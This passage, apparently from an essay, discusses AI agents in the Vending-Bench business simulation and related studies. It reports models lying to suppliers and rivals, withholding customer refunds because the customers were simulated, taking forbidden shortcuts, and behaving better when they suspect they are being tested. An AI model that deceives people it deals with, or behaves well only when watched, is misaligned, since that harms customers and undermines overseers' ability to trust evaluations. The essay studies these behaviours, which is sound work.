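People who have discussed the Vending-Bench results disagree about the words "whatever it takes". Some think the instruction makes the misconduct hard to interpret, because the model may have understood it as permission. An honest person can lie in a board game about deception without doing anything wrong. Others think the instruction makes the test fair. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be purely obedient, so the model's good behaviour has to come from its own standards, and an order to make money should test them.

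Both points are fair, but the second matters more to the packers. A company that would never tell its software to cheat might still tell it to do whatever it takes, meaning only that it should work hard.

The models also often detect that they are in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't accept this as an excuse. He argues, according to Inc. Russia, that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. Detecting the simulation could make a model's conduct better or worse. Fable 5 justified not paying customers on the grounds that they weren't real. Opus 4.8 speculated about what punishments the designers had programmed, and sometimes behaved better as a result.

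By November this had become a serious problem for the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it, such as every product having a set price sensitivity. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result.

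A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop is large, but the results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one task.

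Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked the model's internal sense of being in a test to a choice it made, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic does little to estimate whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

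All of these results also depend on how the models were trained. Every model in Vending-Bench had the same written objective, yet Astra never lied and Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals. The difference must therefore come largely from what the models had learned beforehand. A company that wants a humane agent can do a good deal to get one, but it has to do so when it picks or trains the model. A later version of a model can also behave quite differently from an earlier one, as GPT-6 Sol did after GPT-5.5.

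A missing refund doesn't harm a simulated customer, and real customers have sometimes benefited from AI shopkeepers. Before the year-long simulation in which Opus 4.6 acted ruthlessly, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude model run a real vending machine in Anthropic's offices. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it lost money at first, partly because the staff talked it into steep discounts. That model was older than Opus 4.6, so we can't tell whether it was generous because the customers were real or because it was bad at business.

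Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco with $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. Of these agents, Luna comes closest to the warehouse system's position, since its decisions affect people who need their wages. But the founders aren't seeking retail profits, and they say they monitor every interaction. Luna's employees have people above the AI watching how it treats them, which the packers can't count on.
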